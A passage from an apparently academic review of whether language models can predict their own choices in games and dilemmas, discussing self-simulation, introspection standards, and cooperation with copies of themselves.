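Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that ordinary training teaches models such tendencies, but Plunkett and colleagues' first experiment is a partial counterexample. The models learned to report their weights as a by-product of learning to choose, with no reward for reporting them. Reasoning training might have a similar side effect because it repeatedly adjusts a model according to its own answers, but the comparisons above show no sign of this. The doubt therefore seems justified for models as they are usually trained, although it doesn't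 imply that self-prediction is impossible.

### Self-simulation as self-knowledge or as playing twice

When a reasoning model predicts its move in a one-shot game by simulating its own play, the prediction may well be accurate, and another model that reasons differently may not be able to match it. Whether this counts as self-knowledge depends on how one defines the term.

Under Binder and colleagues' broad definition, a model has introspective access to a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with the same training data doesn't. Self-simulation can meet this condition, and they suggest it may explain their own results, with the model simulating itself internally rather than in writing. Plunkett and colleagues accept self-simulation as introspection but call it a limited kind, since it reveals what the model would do but not why.

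The "transparent" account of human self-knowledge, which Singh and colleagues mention but don't target, also supports counting a model's reasoning about the dilemma as self-knowledge. On this account, people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. By analogy, a person asked "what would you do?" can answer by considering what to do. A model that thinks through the dilemma and reports "I would defect" would then be using an ordinary method of self-knowledge.

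*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Anyone with access to a model can give it the game and observe its move, so self-simulation that takes as much computation as playing doesn't count as introspection. Singh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They accept that self-simulation involves privileged access, but argue that the model can do it without representing its own states.

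Song, Lederman and colleagues tested their standard by asking models whether their sampling temperature was high or low. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models nearly always answered "high" after being asked to write a crazy sentence and "low" after being asked to write a factual one. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than that of other models, and did no better than chance at either. A model that can't detect its temperature may correctly predict its most likely move but not how often it will choose that move. Replaying the game repeatedly avoids this problem if the replays run at the same temperature as the game.

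Letting a model think when it plays but not when it predicts would help show whether it predicts by replaying the decision or by drawing on stored self-knowledge. GPT-4o is a useful example because, in Li and Shirado's public-goods game, 15 reasoning steps lowered its contribution rate from 96% to 33%. The table gives the expected agreement between a prediction and a move made after 15 steps.

| How the model predicts | Predicts "contribute" | Agreement with reasoned play |
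|---|---|---|
| Replays the game with 15 reasoning steps | 33% | 56% |
| Reports the move it would make at once | 96% | 34% |
| Knows its more common move after reasoning | 0% | 67% |

If accurate predictions come only from playing twice, removing the reasoning should cut agreement from 56% to 34%. If the model has stored knowledge of its habits, agreement could stay high or rise to 67%. If the model simulates itself internally, as Binder and colleagues suggest, it should predict immediate moves correctly but fail on moves that follow long reasoning, which is consistent with their models' failures on long outputs. The test needs a model whose reasoning changes its moves, so it would be of little use for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose overall cooperation rate barely changed with thinking.

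Naphade and colleagues ran a version of this test on ethical dilemmas. They had GPT-5.2 choose after reasoning, choose without reasoning, and predict, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were, so it was evidently doing more than reporting its immediate preference.

That doesn't yet show that it knew how its reasoning would end. The researchers measured distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalizes confident errors. Suppose the model chooses A 60% of the time after reasoning and 99% of the time without it. The divergence for its immediate choices is

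0.6 ln(0.6/0.99) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.01) ≈ 1.18.

For an uninformative prediction of 50%, it is only 0.02. A model could therefore appear to predict its reasoned choices just by being less certain. Useful checks would be another model's predictions under the same conditions and the score of a constant 50% prediction.

Even a model that is allowed to reason may not simulate the situation it is asked about. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 on decisions about loans, promotions and similar matters that mentioned a person's race and gender. When the models were asked what they would have decided without that information, their answers were further from the decisions they actually made without it than their ordinary answers were. On a log-odds scale, the average error rose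 from 1.34 to 5.46 for Qwen and from 3.85 to 9.24 for GPT-4.1.

The models did much better when the researchers showed them the answer of a fresh copy that had received only the relevant facts. This is literal self-simulation, and any third party could also run the copy. In a bargaining game, a model that has already seen its offer rejected may be similarly bad at saying what it would have offered at the start. Asking the question in a new conversation is more reliable than asking the model to imagine one.

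### Games against a copy

A model that plays against a copy of itself can predict its partner by predicting itself. If two copies are certain to make the same move in a prisoner's dilemma, they will either both cooperate or both defect, and each gets a higher payoff if both cooperate. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, since one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's.

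For those who accept the argument, its strength depends on how uniform the model's play is. Let d be the probability that the partner cooperates if the model cooperates, minus the probability that the partner cooperates if the model defects. With Li and Shirado's payoffs, a player gains twice as much from a partner's cooperation as it gives up by cooperating, so the model does better on average by cooperating if d is above 1/2.

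When copies always make the same move, d is 1. If each copy cooperates independently with a known probability, d is 0, because one copy's move adds no information about the other's. Suppose instead that the rate of cooperation is unknown and the model treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The expected rate is then 2/3 if the model cooperates and 1/3 if it defects, so d is only 1/3 and defecting has the higher expected payoff. A model therefore needs some information about its own play to determine whether the argument applies.

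*The AI in the Mirror* tested whether models play differently when they think they are facing themselves. In each of 20 rounds, two players could contribute up to 10 points to a pool that was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. Each contributed point returned 0.8 points to the contributor, or 1.6 if the partner matched it. The researchers told the models either that they were playing another AI agent or that they were playing a model with their own name. The second statement was false in these two-player games, because GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3-235B.

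Telling models that their partner was the same model raised contributions by 2.0 to 3.3 points when both players were instructed to maximize their own points. This fits the argument for cooperating with a copy. But the same information lowered contributions by 0.4 to 2.8 points when both were instructed to prioritize collective welfare. A model that expected its copy to follow the same cooperative instructions would have had little reason to contribute less.

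The effects were much smaller when the researchers reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the rules and no longer asked for reasoning before each move. With selfish instructions, the average changes ranged from −0.6 to +0.5 points. Because the researchers made these changes together, the smaller effects can't be attributed to the lack of reasoning.

A model may also cooperate with a copy because it thinks their moves are linked, without recognizing anything about itself. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, separated the effect of facing a copy from the effect of correlated decisions, using seven leading models and more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose decisions were described as correlated with theirs as they did with a correlated copy. Cooperation with a copy is therefore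 poor evidence that a model can foresee its own move, since an experimenter can get the same cooperation with a stranger by saying the moves are linked.

Successful coordination between copies of a model is also weak evidence that the model can predict itself. If two copies have to choose the same one of two options and each independently picks A 90% of the time, they match in 82% of games even if neither predicts anything. Binder and colleagues found that training models to predict themselves didn't clearly improve their ability to coordinate with copies. A better test would be to ask a model to predict its copy's move before playing, and to ask another model for the same prediction.

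Za and colleagues also provide a strong outside predictor to compare with a model's self-predictions. Their simple method needs the model's moves in only 5 to 10 scenarios to predict its behavior in new ones, and it explains 51% of the variation on average and up to 70%. The model's self-predictions would have to be more accurate than this method to be more useful than a short record of its play.
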